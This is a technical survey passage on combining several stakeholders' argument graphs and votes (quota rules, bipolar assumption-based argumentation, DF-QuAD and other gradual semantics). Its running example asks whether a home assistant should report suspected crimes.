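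The ideal extension is the largest admissible set contained in every preferred extension. A semi-stable extension is a complete extension that leaves a minimal set of arguments undecided. The result on acceptable arguments holds for all six semantics in the table, whether "acceptable" means belonging to some extension or to all of them. *Collective Argumentation* (2021) extends this work to graphs with supporting arguments.

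The result on acceptable arguments is the most troubling for a specification. Suppose three stakeholders all accept A, the argument for reporting. The first thinks that B (the assistant mistakes jokes for threats) attacks A, but that the low error rate answers B. The second also thinks that B attacks A, but that B is answered because a person reviews every alarm. The third doesn't see B as an objection to A. B's attack on A gets two votes out of three, and each reply to B gets one. The majority graph therefore contains the attack on A but neither reply to B, so A is rejected even though all three stakeholders accept it.

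Nomination handles this case well because it includes both replies. In general, if a set of arguments is admissible in everyone's graph, then anyone who thinks that an argument attacks the set also thinks that the set attacks that argument, and nomination includes both attacks. But nomination can still reject an argument that everyone accepts. For example, one person may think that y attacks x and z attacks y, so x is acceptable because z defends it. Another may think that z attacks y and x attacks z, so x is acceptable because nothing attacks it. Nomination combines their attacks into a cycle of three, in which x is no longer acceptable.

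Chen and Endriss see some appeal in nomination because it keeps any conflict that even one member raises. That may suit a small panel of experts. In a public consultation, though, somebody will probably draw an arrow in each direction between almost any two contested arguments, so the grounded extension will usually be empty. The example with 999 people is another reason against nomination.

Coste-Marquis and colleagues think it can be right to drop an argument that everyone accepted, since people may all accept an argument only because each of them is unaware of some attack on it. This defence doesn't fit the case of the two replies, where the stakeholders knew about the objection and two of them had answered it. The theorems show that any such rule fails for some combination of graphs, but they don't show that it fails often, so a drafter who uses majority voting can check afterwards whether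 a unanimous verdict has disappeared.

### Why a veto is needed to avoid cycles

This is a slightly simplified sketch of Chen and Endriss's proof for cycles. If a rule is independent and neutral, a single list of *winning coalitions* describes it completely. The rule includes an attack exactly when the attack's supporters form a coalition on the list. Suppose nobody has a veto. Then for each person we can choose a winning coalition that doesn't include them.

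Next, we draw a cycle of attacks through every argument. Since there are at least as many arguments as people, the cycle has at least as many attacks as there are chosen coalitions. We assign each attack a coalition of supporters, using every chosen coalition at least once and repeating some as needed. Each person is missing from at least one coalition, so each person's graph lacks at least one attack of the cycle and is acyclic. But each attack has the support of a winning coalition, so the combined graph contains the whole cycle. A rule that preserves acyclicity must therefore give someone a veto. The same construction proves the result about the grounded extension, because every argument in the combined graph has an attacker.

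Conversely, if someone has a veto, the combined graph contains only attacks from that person's graph, and removing attacks from an acyclic graph can't create a cycle.

The requirement of at least as many arguments as people fits a committee better than a public consultation. With many people and few arguments, a high quota can prevent cycles without giving anyone a veto. Each attack in a cycle of k attacks must meet the quota, but a person whose own graph is acyclic can vote for at most k − 1 of those attacks. If n people all have acyclic graphs over m arguments, any quota above n(m − 1)/m therefore rules out every cycle. For 1,000 people, a quota of 801 is enough with five arguments, and 951 is enough with twenty.

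However, a quota this high leaves most disputed conflicts out of the combined graph. If 800 of the 1,000 people think that B attacks A, a quota of 801 excludes the attack, and the group may accept both arguments. A high quota also makes objections hard to establish. This favours reporting in the reporting example, because the objections there attack the proposal to report.

### Which assumption to give up

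Dropping independence leaves the most options. Coste-Marquis and colleagues mention that a distance-based rule can guarantee a result without cycles by searching only acyclic graphs. But in the example of the three studies, the acyclic graphs with the smallest total distance are exactly the three that people submitted, so the rule doesn't resolve the disagreement. Each has a total distance of 4, while the excluded cycle has a total distance of 3.

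Chen and Endriss also warn that distance-based rules are computationally intractable. Five arguments allow about a million graphs, which a computer can check one by one, but ten arguments allow 2^90. The plain sum without restrictions avoids this problem, but only because it is majority voting on each arrow, which is independent and therefore subject to the theorems. Under the other distance-based rules, a vote on one arrow can change whether an apparently unrelated arrow is included, which is awkward to explain to the people who drew them. Independence is also closely linked to strategy-proofness in voting, so dropping it may make manipulation easier.

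What Endriss and Grandi call a *representative-voter rule* needs less computation but isn't independent. It returns one of the submitted graphs, such as the one closest to the majority graph, so it preserves any property that all the submitted graphs share, including the acceptability of A. The rule isn't a dictatorship, because the choice of graph depends on what everyone submits. In the example with two replies, all three graphs are equally close to the majority graph, but A is acceptable whichever one the rule picks. The drawback is that the result contains only one person's reasons, so a stakeholder who knew of a good reply which that person had missed would be right to complain.

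Delobelle, Haret and colleagues (2016) take a different approach in *Merging of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, using merging operators that satisfy a set of rationality postulates. They found that producing a single framework from the merger is itself a subtle problem.

Giving up neutrality helps less. Chen and Endriss (2017), in *Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, describe a rule for two people and two arguments that includes an attack from x to y if either person supports it, but an attack from y to x only if both do. If the rule includes both attacks, at least one person must have drawn both, so that person's graph already had a cycle. The rule therefore preserves acyclicity, and neither person can veto every attack. But somebody has to choose in advance which argument will be easier to defeat. Giving up neutrality also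 doesn't avoid the dictatorship results. The 2017 paper assumes neutrality in its theorem on acceptable arguments, but the later journal version derives it from the other conditions, so there is no separate assumption to drop.

A more natural way to treat arrows differently is to let experts decide the ones in their field. The engineer would rule on arrows about the detector, and the lawyer on arrows about the promise. Chen and Endriss cite a result by Li that limits this approach too. If the combined graph must always have a stable extension, giving experts this right conflicts with basic efficiency requirements.

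The remaining assumption is that everyone works with the same fixed set of arguments. Letting people bring different arguments is more realistic, but it doesn't avoid the theorems by itself, because any rule that allows different arguments must also handle the case where everyone brings the same ones. It also requires guessing what people think about arguments they have never considered. Using fewer arguments does help, because the dictatorship theorems apply only when there are at least four or five arguments, and the veto theorems only when there are at least as many arguments as people. A drafter could therefore break a large dispute into small graphs and settle each one separately, at the risk of losing an attack between arguments in different graphs.

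## What do supporting arguments and explicit assumptions add?

The victims' charity argues that early reports have prevented violence (E). This is a reason for A (the assistant should report suspected crimes), but an attack graph can't represent it as one because E doesn't attack any other argument. Linking E to A takes a new kind of arrow, one that shows support. B' (the error rate is low) doesn't need a support arrow because it helps A by attacking B.

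A *bipolar* framework adds a support relation to the attack relation. Chen's *Collective Argumentation* places one restriction on the two relations, that no argument may both attack and support the same target. Deciding what support means is harder. Karamlou, Cyras and Toni point out in *Complexity results and algorithms for bipolar argumentation* that support has several interpretations, two of which are close to opposites.

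### One arrow, two meanings

Suppose the charity and the regulator both draw a support arrow from E to A but mean different things by it. The charity means that the assistant should report because early reports have prevented violence. This is *deductive* support, which means that anyone who accepts E must also accept A. The regulator means that reporting people to the police is defensible only if it has been shown to prevent violence. This is *necessary* support, which means that anyone who accepts A must also accept E.

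The difference matters once an objection succeeds. If a review finds that the violence would have been prevented anyway, E is rejected. On the regulator's reading, A must then be rejected too, but on the charity's reading it has lost one reason and may still be accepted.

Suppose that E is sound, but B defeats A because the assistant mistakes jokes for threats. The regulator can still accept E. On the charity's reading, nobody can accept E while rejecting A, so E must be rejected too. Because the assistant is bad at recognising jokes, the group would have to deny that early reports ever prevented violence.

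The charity probably means something weaker, that E counts in favour of A but could be outweighed. Neither reading expresses this, though methods that give arguments numerical strengths come closer.

Each reading also implies attacks that nobody stated explicitly. If accepting E commits you to accepting A, and A attacks some argument for silence, then E attacks that argument too. Chen calls this a *supported attack*. If A can't be accepted without E, then anything that attacks E also attacks A, which is a *secondary attack*.

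Adding supporting arguments also has opposite effects under deductive and necessary support. Lauren, Belardinelli and Toni (2021), in *Aggregating Bipolar Opinions (With Appendix)*, use the example of Brexit, where two arguments support leaving the EU: its immigration policies hurt the British economy, and its membership fees are too high. Under deductive support, accepting either argument commits someone to leaving. Under necessary support, leaving requires both, so each added argument gives opponents another way to defeat the conclusion. A stakeholder who adds supporting arguments to a clause may therefore make it easier to reject if the support is treated as necessary.

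Support also has an *evidential* reading, in which some arguments need no support and every other argument must have support from at least one of them. The rest of this section uses the deductive and necessary readings because work on combining people's views concentrates on them.

### Writing the assumptions down

Assumption-based argumentation (ABA) makes such commitments explicit. A framework consists of a language of sentences, a set of rules, a set of assumptions, and a *contrary* for each assumption. The rule "*report* ← *reliable*, *permitted*" means that the sentences on the right together yield the one on the left. A *deduction* is a tree of rules with a conclusion at the root and assumptions at the leaves. One set of assumptions attacks another if the first yields the contrary of an assumption in the second.

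In the reporting example, let *reliable* be the assumption that the assistant's alarms are reliable, and *permitted* the assumption that the promise of confidentiality leaves room for reports. Together they yield *report*. Let *jokes* be the assumption that the assistant mistakes jokes for threats. A further rule derives the contrary of *reliable* from *jokes*, so the set {*jokes*} attacks {*reliable*, *permitted*} by contradicting *reliable*. The objection about confidentiality would attack *permitted* instead, but the abstract graph shows both objections only as attacks on A.

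Drafters also no longer have to remember to draw each attack. If a later clause says the assistant should alert the user's family, and its rule relies on the assumption *reliable*, the objection about jokes applies to that clause automatically. This partly solves the missing-arrow problem, although a drafter can still leave out a rule.

An assumption's contrary is the sentence that the framework defines as counting against it. The contrary need not be the assumption's negation, and two assumptions can share one. Somebody therefore has to choose the contraries, and stakeholders could reasonably disagree about that choice.

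Many ABA frameworks are *flat*. *Non-flat ABA Is an Instance of Bipolar Argumentation*, by Ulbricht, Potyka and colleagues, explains that in a flat framework, assumptions can only be assumed, not derived by rules. Support between assumptions breaks this restriction, because rules then derive one assumption from another.

*Bipolar ABA* is a non-flat version with very simple rules. Each rule has exactly one assumption on the right, and on the left either another assumption (a support) or the contrary of an assumption (an attack). Writing c(A) for the contrary of A, the original reporting example becomes six rules:

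- c(A) ← B and c(A) ← C
- c(B) ← B' and c(B') ← B
- c(C) ← C' and c(C') ← C

The charity adds the rule A ← E, and the regulator adds E ← A. The apparent single arrow is now two different rules, so anyone comparing the rule sets can see the disagreement.

Because it is this simple, bipolar ABA can't express reasons that work only in combination. It can't include the rule that *reliable* and *permitted* together yield *report*, because that rule has two assumptions on the right. A has to be included as its own assumption.

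### What each reading accepts

A set of assumptions is *closed* if it contains every assumption that its members yield. Under the charity's rule, {E} is not closed, because E yields A. An admissible set in bipolar ABA must be closed and conflict-free, and must attack every closed set that attacks it. Preferred extensions are still the largest admissible sets. A complete extension is an admissible set that contains exactly the assumptions it defends. The *well-founded* extension, which corresponds to the grounded one, is the set of assumptions shared by all complete extensions.

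| | Charity's rule: A ← E | Regulator's rule: E ← A |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred extensions | {B, C}, {B, C'}, {B', C}, {A, B', C', E} | {B, C, E}, {B, C', E}, {B', C, E}, {A, B', C', E} |
| Well-founded extension | {A, B', C', E} | {E} |

As one would expect, in the preferred extensions people who reject reporting have to give up E under the charity's rule but can keep it under the regulator's.

The well-founded extension under the charity's rule is much stranger. Without E, the cautious semantics accepted nothing. With E, an undisputed fact about past cases, it accepts reporting and both replies to the objections, which settles two disputes that E has no bearing on. Nothing attacks E, so every complete extension must contain it. Each must then also contain A, which E yields, and B' and C', which A needs for its defence, so only one complete extension is left.

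If B had no reply, there would be no complete extension, and therefore no well-founded one, because every complete extension would have to contain both B and E, and so both B and A, which conflict. Lauren and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen, whereas admissible, preferred and ideal extensions always exist. They also say that bipolar ABA captures the different readings of support under admissible, preferred and set-stable semantics, but they don't include the well-founded extension in that list. (A *set-stable* extension is closed and conflict-free, and for each assumption outside it, the extension attacks either that assumption or something the assumption yields.) A drafter who wants a cautious result from a graph with supports shouldn't assume that the cautious semantics for attack graphs will carry over.

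A complete extension must include every unattacked argument, but people often reject a claim because they doubt it, even when they have no counterargument. *Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation* (Müller, Vesic and Yun, 2026) addresses this kind of rejection.

### Voting on supports

Chen studies groups that agree on the arguments and the attacks but not on the supports. Under his definitions, an extra support can create supported and secondary attacks, so it can bring a set of arguments into conflict with itself. It can't help defend anything, because defence requires a direct attack, and everybody agrees on those. An admissible set therefore stays admissible when supports are removed.

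This makes unanimity the attractive rule. It keeps only the supports that everyone drew, so the result has no more supports than any one person's framework. A set of arguments that is conflict-free or admissible for everyone stays so in the combined framework, and an argument that everyone finds acceptable under preferred semantics also stays acceptable. When people disagreed about attacks, only dictatorships could guarantee this last property.

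But under unanimity, a single stakeholder can delete any support by not drawing it, as the maker could with the charity's arrow. The guarantee also doesn't extend to whole extensions. Two people may both rule out a further argument, each because of a different support. Unanimity drops both supports, which makes the argument acceptable again. Chen proved that with at least five arguments, dictatorships are the only unanimous, grounded, neutral and independent rules that preserve preferred or stable extensions. He proved the result for preferred extensions separately for necessary support.

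### Voting on rules

Lauren and colleagues allow people to disagree about attacks and supports, and about what support means. Everyone shares the assumptions and contraries, but each person submits their own set of rules. A quota rule then keeps each rule that enough people submitted. An *oligarchic* rule gives some people a veto and keeps exactly the submitted rules that all veto holders accept. It amounts to dictatorship if only one person has a veto and to unanimity if everyone does. Lauren and colleagues concede that oligarchic rules are unfair to people without a veto, but think avoiding conflicts sometimes requires them.

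(From here on, "rule" on its own means a rule inside somebody's framework, such as A ← E, and the voting methods keep their full names.)

If stakeholders vote on arrows, they can adopt a support that they interpret differently, which a majority vote on rules avoids. Suppose the charity submits A ← E, the regulator submits E ← A, and the user submits no support. In a vote on arrows, both submissions count as support from E to A, which wins by two to one, and the drafter has to give it a meaning that only one person intended. In a vote on rules, each rule has one supporter out of three, so a majority vote includes neither. Nomination includes both, so A and E must be accepted or rejected together, which nobody proposed. The majority vote on rules seems to reflect the stakeholders' views most accurately, since neither rule has majority support.

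### Does agreement that two claims are compatible survive?

If every stakeholder thinks that two claims are compatible, the combined framework should not make them conflict. Lauren and colleagues stated as their opening theorem that every quota rule and every oligarchic rule preserves conflict-freeness. Three claims about human review are enough to test this:

- x: The promise of confidentiality covers everything said at home.
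- y: Company staff may not listen to recordings.
- z: A person reviews every alarm.

One stakeholder thinks x yields y but sees no clash between y and z, because outside contractors could do the reviewing. Another thinks y yields the contrary of z but that x doesn't yield y, because the promise only stops the company from selling data. For both of them, {x, z} is conflict-free. Nomination keeps both rules, so x yields the contrary of z through y and therefore attacks z, which makes the theorem false.

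The published proof assumes that if a chain of rules appears in the combined framework, at least one person holds the whole chain. This is true of a single rule, but the rules in a chain can come from different people. In a framework without supports, every attack is a single rule, so Chen and Endriss's corresponding result for attacks is sound.

A higher quota doesn't necessarily help. *Aggregating Bipolar Opinions by Arguing* (Dickie, 2023) gives a counterexample with three people and a quota of two. Each person holds a different two of the three rules in a chain, so nobody sees a conflict between its two ends. But every rule has two supporters, so the combined framework contains the entire chain. Chen gives nearly the same example for supports alone, with three supports in a row leading to an attack that everyone accepts.

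The theorem does hold for oligarchic aggregation rules. Every rule in the result belongs to each veto holder, so any conflict in the result would already exist among each veto holder's own rules.

### Why closed sets survive

Dickie restored the result for quota rules by adding a condition. If a set is both closed and conflict-free for everyone, it remains so under every quota or oligarchic rule.

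This holds because, when a chain of rules in the combined framework starts from a member of such a set S, every assumption it reaches is also in S. If the first rule yields an assumption, that assumption must be in S, because S is closed for the person who holds the rule. The next rule therefore also starts from a member of S, and the same reasoning applies to it. If the chain ended in the contrary of a member of S, its last rule would go directly from one member of S to the contrary of another, and whoever holds that rule would already think that S conflicts with itself. No such rule can exist, because S is conflict-free for everybody.

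The set {x, z} failed because it was not closed for the stakeholder who thinks that x yields y. Accepting x committed that person to y, which the set left out. Adding y gives {x, y, z}, which is closed for both stakeholders but not conflict-free for the one who thinks that y rules out z. The two stakeholders therefore agreed less than they seemed to. A drafter can expose this kind of disagreement by asking people which further claims they think an answer commits them to, and then showing everyone the complete set before any vote.

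This condition is hard to meet in a large group, though, because S must be closed under every rule any participant holds. With thousands of participants, one unusual rule is enough to remove the guarantee.

For sets that aren't closed, Dickie proved that a high enough quota preserves conflict-freeness. Let k be the size of the largest minimal group of rules that produces a conflict, drawn from all the rules anyone submitted. With n people, any quota above n − n/k is enough. If a conflicting group of k rules gets into the result, those rules have at least k times the quota in votes, which is more than n(k − 1). Somebody must then hold more than k − 1 of the k rules, which means all of them, so that person's own rules already produce the conflict. The same argument works for smaller groups.

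For three people, a quota of two is enough when the longest chain has two rules, but a chain of three requires unanimity. For 1,000 people, a quota of 501 is enough for chains of two rules, and 801 for chains of five. The same bound rules out cycles of attacks, and it has the same drawback here. It also rises with the length of people's reasoning, so a group that spells out its intermediate steps needs a higher quota than one that skips them.

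### The other corrections

Dickie, Lauren and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregating bipolar opinions through bipolar assumption-based argumentation*, published the journal version of this work, online in November 2024 and in the issue of June 2025. All three authors of the 2021 paper took part. It proves positive and negative results about which properties quota rules and oligarchic rules preserve. Dickie's thesis works through the errors in the 2021 theorems one by one:

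| Property that holds for everyone | 2021 paper | After Dickie's corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A set is conflict-free | preserved by every quota and oligarchic rule | under quota rules, guaranteed only if the set is closed for everyone or the quota is high enough |
| A set is closed | preserved by every quota and oligarchic rule | the same, with a new proof |
| A set is admissible | preserved by all of them with up to 3 assumptions; nomination is the only quota rule that works from 4 | up to 2; nomination only from 3 |
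| An assumption is acceptable | only dictatorships from 4 assumptions | only dictatorships from 3 |
| A set is a preferred, complete, well-founded or ideal extension | only dictatorships from 5 assumptions | proof fails; from 3, unanimity and every oligarchic rule except dictatorship fail |

The result for admissible sets changes because supports create a second way to defend an argument. Suppose two people both hold that v attacks u and that v supports w. The first also holds that u attacks v directly. The second holds instead that u attacks w, which defeats v too, because nobody can accept v without accepting w. The set {u} is admissible for both people. When their views are combined with a quota of two, the attack from v survives with two votes, but each counterattack has only one, so u has no defence. Unanimity worked well when only the supports were in dispute, but it fails here because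 it discards counterattacks that only some people made, whereas nomination keeps both.

The same two researchers show why acceptability can be lost with only three assumptions, whereas the 2021 paper had declared majority, unanimity and oligarchic rules safe. A dispute with three assumptions is very small, since the reporting example has five before anyone adds a support.

The theorem about whole extensions failed for a different reason. Part of its proof assumes that a cycle of four attacks rules out the preferred extension in question, but such a cycle has two preferred extensions, each made up of alternate members. Dickie didn't find a replacement that covers every quota rule, but proved that with at least five assumptions, no quota above half the group preserves preferred or set-stable extensions. The original conclusion still holds for preferred, complete and well-founded extensions,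 by a different argument. Frameworks with only attacks are a special case of bipolar ABA, and Chen and Endriss had already shown that with five arguments, only dictatorships preserve those extensions in attack-only frameworks. Allowing supports can't help a voting method preserve them, because the method must still handle profiles without supports. This argument doesn't work for set-stable extensions, because nomination preserves them.

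Dickie and colleagues illustrate the method with a case study on combining opinions about the treatment of long COVID patients. Both readings of support arise naturally in medicine. The case for a drug may require a particular diagnosis, while a positive test may be enough to commit a doctor to that diagnosis. The case study illustrates the theorems but doesn't test whether the people whose opinions are combined would accept the result, which is the more pressing question for an AI specification. Dickie's thesis comes closer to addressing that question with ArgSolve, a debate platform built on the same method.

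## How can the number of people behind an argument count?

In the reporting example, the extensions are the same whether three people or three million accept C, the objection that reporting breaks a promise. As Baroni and colleagues note, an abstract graph does not record where an argument came from. Copying an argument makes no difference either, because one accepted attacker is enough to defeat A. Voting on labels counts people, but it can reject A without accepting any reason against it.

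One remedy keeps the extensions and uses votes to choose among them. Rossie, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Satisfaction Semantics for Opinion Based Argumentation*, let people vote for or against each argument or abstain, and they remark that few formal methods use votes this way. A simple rule would pick the preferred extension that agrees with the most individual verdicts. The three stakeholders give 15 verdicts on the five arguments. The regulator's extension matches nine of them, the maker's and the user's match eight each, and {B, C} matches six. The rule therefore picks the regulator's extension by a margin of one verdict, and the assistant reports.

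Most of the work on votes uses gradual semantics instead, which give each argument a number for its strength.

### From votes to strengths

A *quantitative bipolar argumentation framework* is a bipolar framework that also gives each argument a *base score*, usually between 0 and 1, which is its strength before accounting for its attackers and supporters. A gradual semantics then computes the final strength.

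A widely used one is DF-QuAD, short for Discontinuity-Free Quantitative Argumentation Debate. Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016), in *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates*, designed it for decisions that involve several stakeholders with conflicting views. It works in three steps:

1. Combine the strengths of the attackers into one number, v−. Two attackers with strengths x and y give x + y − xy, a third combines with that result in the same way, and no attackers give 0.
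2. Combine the supporters into v+ by the same formula.
3. Adjust the base score τ. If v− is at least as large as v+, the final strength is τ − τ(v− − v+). Otherwise it is τ + (1 − τ)(v+ − v−).

In the first two steps, each extra argument closes part of the gap between the total and 1, so the total can't exceed 1. Two copies of an objection therefore weaken an argument more than one copy does, which gives people a reason to submit duplicates or exaggerate scores. The third step moves the strength from τ towards 0 or 1, by a fraction of the distance equal to the difference between v− and v+.

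DF-QuAD was first defined for graphs without cycles, so for now we have to leave out the replies B' (the error rate is low) and C' (the promise makes an exception for serious danger). A starts at 0.5, and B and C both have a base score of 1/3, the share of stakeholders who accept each one. Then v− = 1/3 + 1/3 − 1/9 = 5/9 and v+ = 0, so A ends at 0.5 − 0.5 × 5/9 = 2/9, or about 0.22.

*Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) also starts proposals at 0.5 and treats a final strength below 0.5 as net opposition. By that standard the assistant should not report, but voting on the premises gave the opposite answer from the same votes.

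The main reason is that premise-based voting reduces each vote to full acceptance or full rejection. Objections B and C each lose by two to one, so neither has any weight when the group decides on A. Under DF-QuAD, each objection keeps a third of its force, and their combined force is more than half of full strength.

The outcome also depends on the threshold. If B and C had a strength of 0, A would stay at 0.5, which Cunningham and colleagues would treat as neither support nor opposition. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) counts 0.5 as a yes. A can't rise above 0.5 without an argument supporting it. If one person in 1,000 accepts B and nobody accepts C, A falls to 0.4995, so one person can be enough to defeat the proposal. A drafter who wants to use this threshold has to include the arguments for reporting in the graph as well as those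 against it.

The victims' charity's argument E (early reports have prevented violence) can now count in favour of A without forcing anyone to accept A. If two of the three stakeholders accept E, v+ is 2/3 and A ends at about 0.56, so the assistant reports.

The answer can also depend on how the drafter draws the replies. In this table, E is absent, and the base scores are 0.5 for A, 1/3 for B and C, and 2/3 for B' and C'.

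| How the replies enter the graph | Final strength of A |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.22 |
| B and B' attack each other, and so do C and C' | 0.37 |
| B' attacks B, and C' attacks C | 0.40 |
| B' and C' support A | 0.67 |

Every row has the same votes. The drafter could reasonably treat "The error rate is low" as either an answer to an objection or a reason to report, and the assistant's conduct depends on that choice.

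### What people vote on

*Social Abstract Argumentation* (Leite and Martins, 2011) added votes to Dung's frameworks with online debates in mind. *A note on the uniqueness of models in social abstract argumentation* (Amgoud, Bonzon and colleagues, 2017) gives the details. People vote for or against each argument. An argument with p votes for and q against has a base score of p/(p + q + ε), where ε is a small positive number, and an argument with no votes scores 0. In the version called the simple product semantics, an argument's final strength is its base score times (1 − v−), which is what DF-QuAD gives when an argument has no supporters.

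This method allows cycles, so it can handle the original five-argument graph. With ε = 0.1 and A's base score now also taken from votes, the final strengths are about 0.14 for B and C, 0.55 for B' and C', and 0.24 for A.

In *Quantitative Argumentation Debates with Votes for Opinion Polling* (2017), Rago and Toni apply DF-QuAD, which allows supports but not cycles, to opinion polls. Each participant votes for or against every argument, or casts a neutral vote. With N participants, an argument with p votes for and q against has a base score of 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − q)/N, so a neutral vote counts as half a vote in favour.

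The two scoring rules treat participants who don't vote very differently. If ten of 1,000 participants vote for an argument and the rest don't vote, its base score is 0.99 under the first rule and 0.505 under the second. An argument nobody has voted on scores 0 under the first and 0.5 under the second. In a public consultation most people will skip most arguments, so the choice of rule could easily decide the outcome.

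If votes set A's base score in Rago and Toni's method, that score is 1/3 instead of 0.5, and A falls to about 0.15 when B and C are the only other arguments. This arguably counts the same opinion twice. The maker votes against A because of B, and their vote for B then lowers A again.

Rago and Toni proved that extra votes for an argument never reduce its strength if its attackers and supporters stay the same. More unusually, their poll questions people whose votes seem inconsistent. Someone who votes for reporting and also accepts C, but accepts no argument in favour of reporting, has to say why. They can change either vote or add a supporting argument, which is how E might enter the debate. They can't reply that C isn't an objection to reporting, an option Rago and Toni leave to later work.

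If people don't keep switching their votes back and forth, every participant passes this consistency test by the end of the process. Rago and Toni then call the group "collectively rational", but the term describes the individuals, not their combined verdict. The maker, the user and the regulator all pass the test already, and they still face the discursive dilemma.

Ganzer-Ripoll, Criado and colleagues (2018), in *Combining Social Choice Theory and Argumentation*, point out that nobody had investigated the social-choice properties of that method. Their own *target-oriented discussion framework* is an acyclic graph in which every argument bears directly or indirectly on one proposal, the target. People label arguments in, out or undecided, and are allowed to contradict themselves. The framework produces a label for each argument rather than a strength.

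Ganzer-Ripoll and colleagues want this result to be *coherent*. Each accepted supporter or rejected attacker counts as a point for an argument, and each accepted attacker or rejected supporter counts as a point against it. The result is coherent if every accepted (in) argument has at least as many points for it as against it, and every rejected (out) argument has at least as many points against it as for it. They compare four ways of combining the labels. The table applies these to A with only its attackers in the graph, and then to the earlier case in which all three stakeholders oppose reporting but each accepts a different one of three objections.

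| Function | Basis for an argument's label | A in the reporting example | A when everyone rejects it | Always coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | direct votes | out | out | no |
| Opinion-first | direct votes, with points for and against breaking ties | out | out | no |
| Support-first | points for and against, with direct votes breaking ties | in | in | yes |
| Balanced | both, with equal weight | undecided | undecided | yes |

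All four functions accept any combination of labellings and treat all participants alike. Support-first gives the same results as premise-based voting here, and it too can override a unanimous verdict. Ganzer-Ripoll and colleagues recommend the balanced function because it guarantees coherence and satisfies more of the other properties than support-first does. However, the balanced function returns "undecided" in both home assistant cases.

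Coherence is also a weak requirement. If majorities accept A, accept B and reject C, then A has one point for it and one against it, and the balanced function accepts it. The specification would then instruct the assistant to report suspected crimes while also recording that the assistant mistakes jokes for threats.

The balanced function took a few seconds to compute on randomly generated debates with 500 arguments and 10,000 participants. By comparison, twelve real consultations on the French platform Parlement et Citoyens averaged about 1,250 participants and six arguments per proposed article.

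### Does a share of votes measure strength?

A base score can represent almost anything. *Aggregative Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Munro, Bloch and Lesot, 2026) lists positive votes, confidence in a source, and the bias of a neuron in a neural network. Han and colleagues have AI models set the scores. The survey *Social Argumentation Systems* (Bikakis, Flouris and colleagues, Journal of Applied Logics, 2025) mentions popularity and prior expert assessments. The formulas work the same way for all of these, so they can't show whether a given interpretation makes sense.

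Using votes as base scores is awkward because people can agree that an objection is true without thinking it matters much. If every stakeholder accepted that reports take up police time, that objection would have a base score of 1, and under DF-QuAD it would reduce an unsupported A to 0. A better ballot would ask separately whether the objection is true and how much it counts against reporting. *Equilibrium States in Numerical Argumentation Networks* (2014) describes a version of social abstract argumentation in which people vote on attacks as well as arguments, and Han and colleagues use weights on arrows for a similar purpose.

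Vote shares also don't show which stakeholders accepted which arguments. In the reporting example, B and C have different supporters, so two-thirds of the stakeholders accept at least one objection to A. If the same person had accepted both, only a third would. DF-QuAD computes 5/9 in both cases, which is correct only if accepting one objection is statistically independent of accepting the other.

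### How much depends on the formula

DF-QuAD has several alternatives. The *quadratic energy* semantics adds up the supporters' strengths and subtracts the attackers' to get a total s, then moves the base score τ a fraction s²/(1 + s²) of the way towards 1 if s is positive, or towards 0 if s is negative. The *Euler-based* semantics uses the same total but sets the strength to 1 − (1 − τ²)/(1 + τeˢ).

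| Semantics | A with B and C attacking | A with B' and C' also supporting |
|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Euler-based | 0.40 | 0.62 |

In this example, the choice of formula changes the score but not whether it is above or below 0.5, so how the graph is drawn matters more. In other cases, the formula can move the score across 0.5. If a proposal starts at 0.5 and has one objection that 90% of people accept and three supporting reasons that 40% accept each, DF-QuAD gives 0.44 and quadratic energy gives 0.54, because DF-QuAD favours one strong argument over several weaker ones.

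Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, report that one claim about AI and jobs scores 0.62, 0.41, 0.37 and 0.19 under four established semantics. The 0.62 appears to be an error, since the formula they print for that semantics gives 0.35. With that correction, all four scores are below 0.5, but the highest is still about twice the lowest.

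Their other criticisms are valid, and they matter most when people are unanimous. Under DF-QuAD, if everyone accepts one argument for a clause and one against, further arguments on either side have no effect. Under the Euler-based semantics, no objection can lower a clause with a base score of 1, and a clause that starts at 0.5 can't fall below 0.25. Quadratic energy avoids these problems but depends only on the difference between the two sides, so two attackers against no supporters have the same effect as 102 against 100. Alfano and colleagues propose semantics that scale the difference by the total.

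Researchers usually choose among semantics by listing principles that a good one should satisfy, such as *weakening*: an argument whose attackers outmatch its supporters should end below its base score. DF-QuAD fails this principle in the unanimous case. But several semantics can satisfy the same principles. Alfano and colleagues' new semantics satisfy all twelve on their list, but so does quadratic energy, which they consider unsatisfactory. Munro and colleagues treat attackers and supporters separately, and tested 515 semantics of this form on a single example to show how widely the behaviour varies. A drafter could at least compute each clause under several semantics and send any clause whose outcome reverses between them back for discussion.

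### Cycles

When two arguments attack each other, the strength of each depends on the strength of the other, so the usual approach is to start from the base scores and recompute until the strengths settle. In the reporting example, they settle at 1/7 for B and 4/7 for B'. If both base scores were 1, both strengths would alternate between 0 and 1 forever under DF-QuAD.

There may be more than one set of stable numbers. Leite and Martins proved that their method always has a solution, and that it has only one if, for every argument, the base score times the number of attackers is below 1. The reporting example meets this condition. They conjectured that the simple product semantics always has a unique solution, but Amgoud and colleagues found a counterexample with four arguments in a ring, each attacking both its neighbours and each with a single vote in favour. In one solution, all four arguments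 have a strength of about 0.37. In the other two, the arguments in one opposite pair each have a strength of 0.89 and those in the other pair each have 0.01. These three solutions match the framework's empty grounded extension and its two preferred extensions, so the numbers do not remove the ambiguity in this case.

Dividing every base score by the number of arguments restores uniqueness, but then irrelevant arguments can affect the ranking. Amgoud and colleagues give an example in which adding 1,000 unconnected arguments reverses the ranking of two others.

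Alfano and colleagues proved that a smoothed version of one of their semantics always settles if no argument belongs to more than one cycle, which is true of the reporting example. For other graphs, they can guarantee that it settles by limiting how much attackers and supporters count, but this ties the result more closely to the base scores. Without that limit, their semantics settled for at least 95% of benchmark graphs with up to 3,000 arguments.

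## How can different rankings of values be combined?

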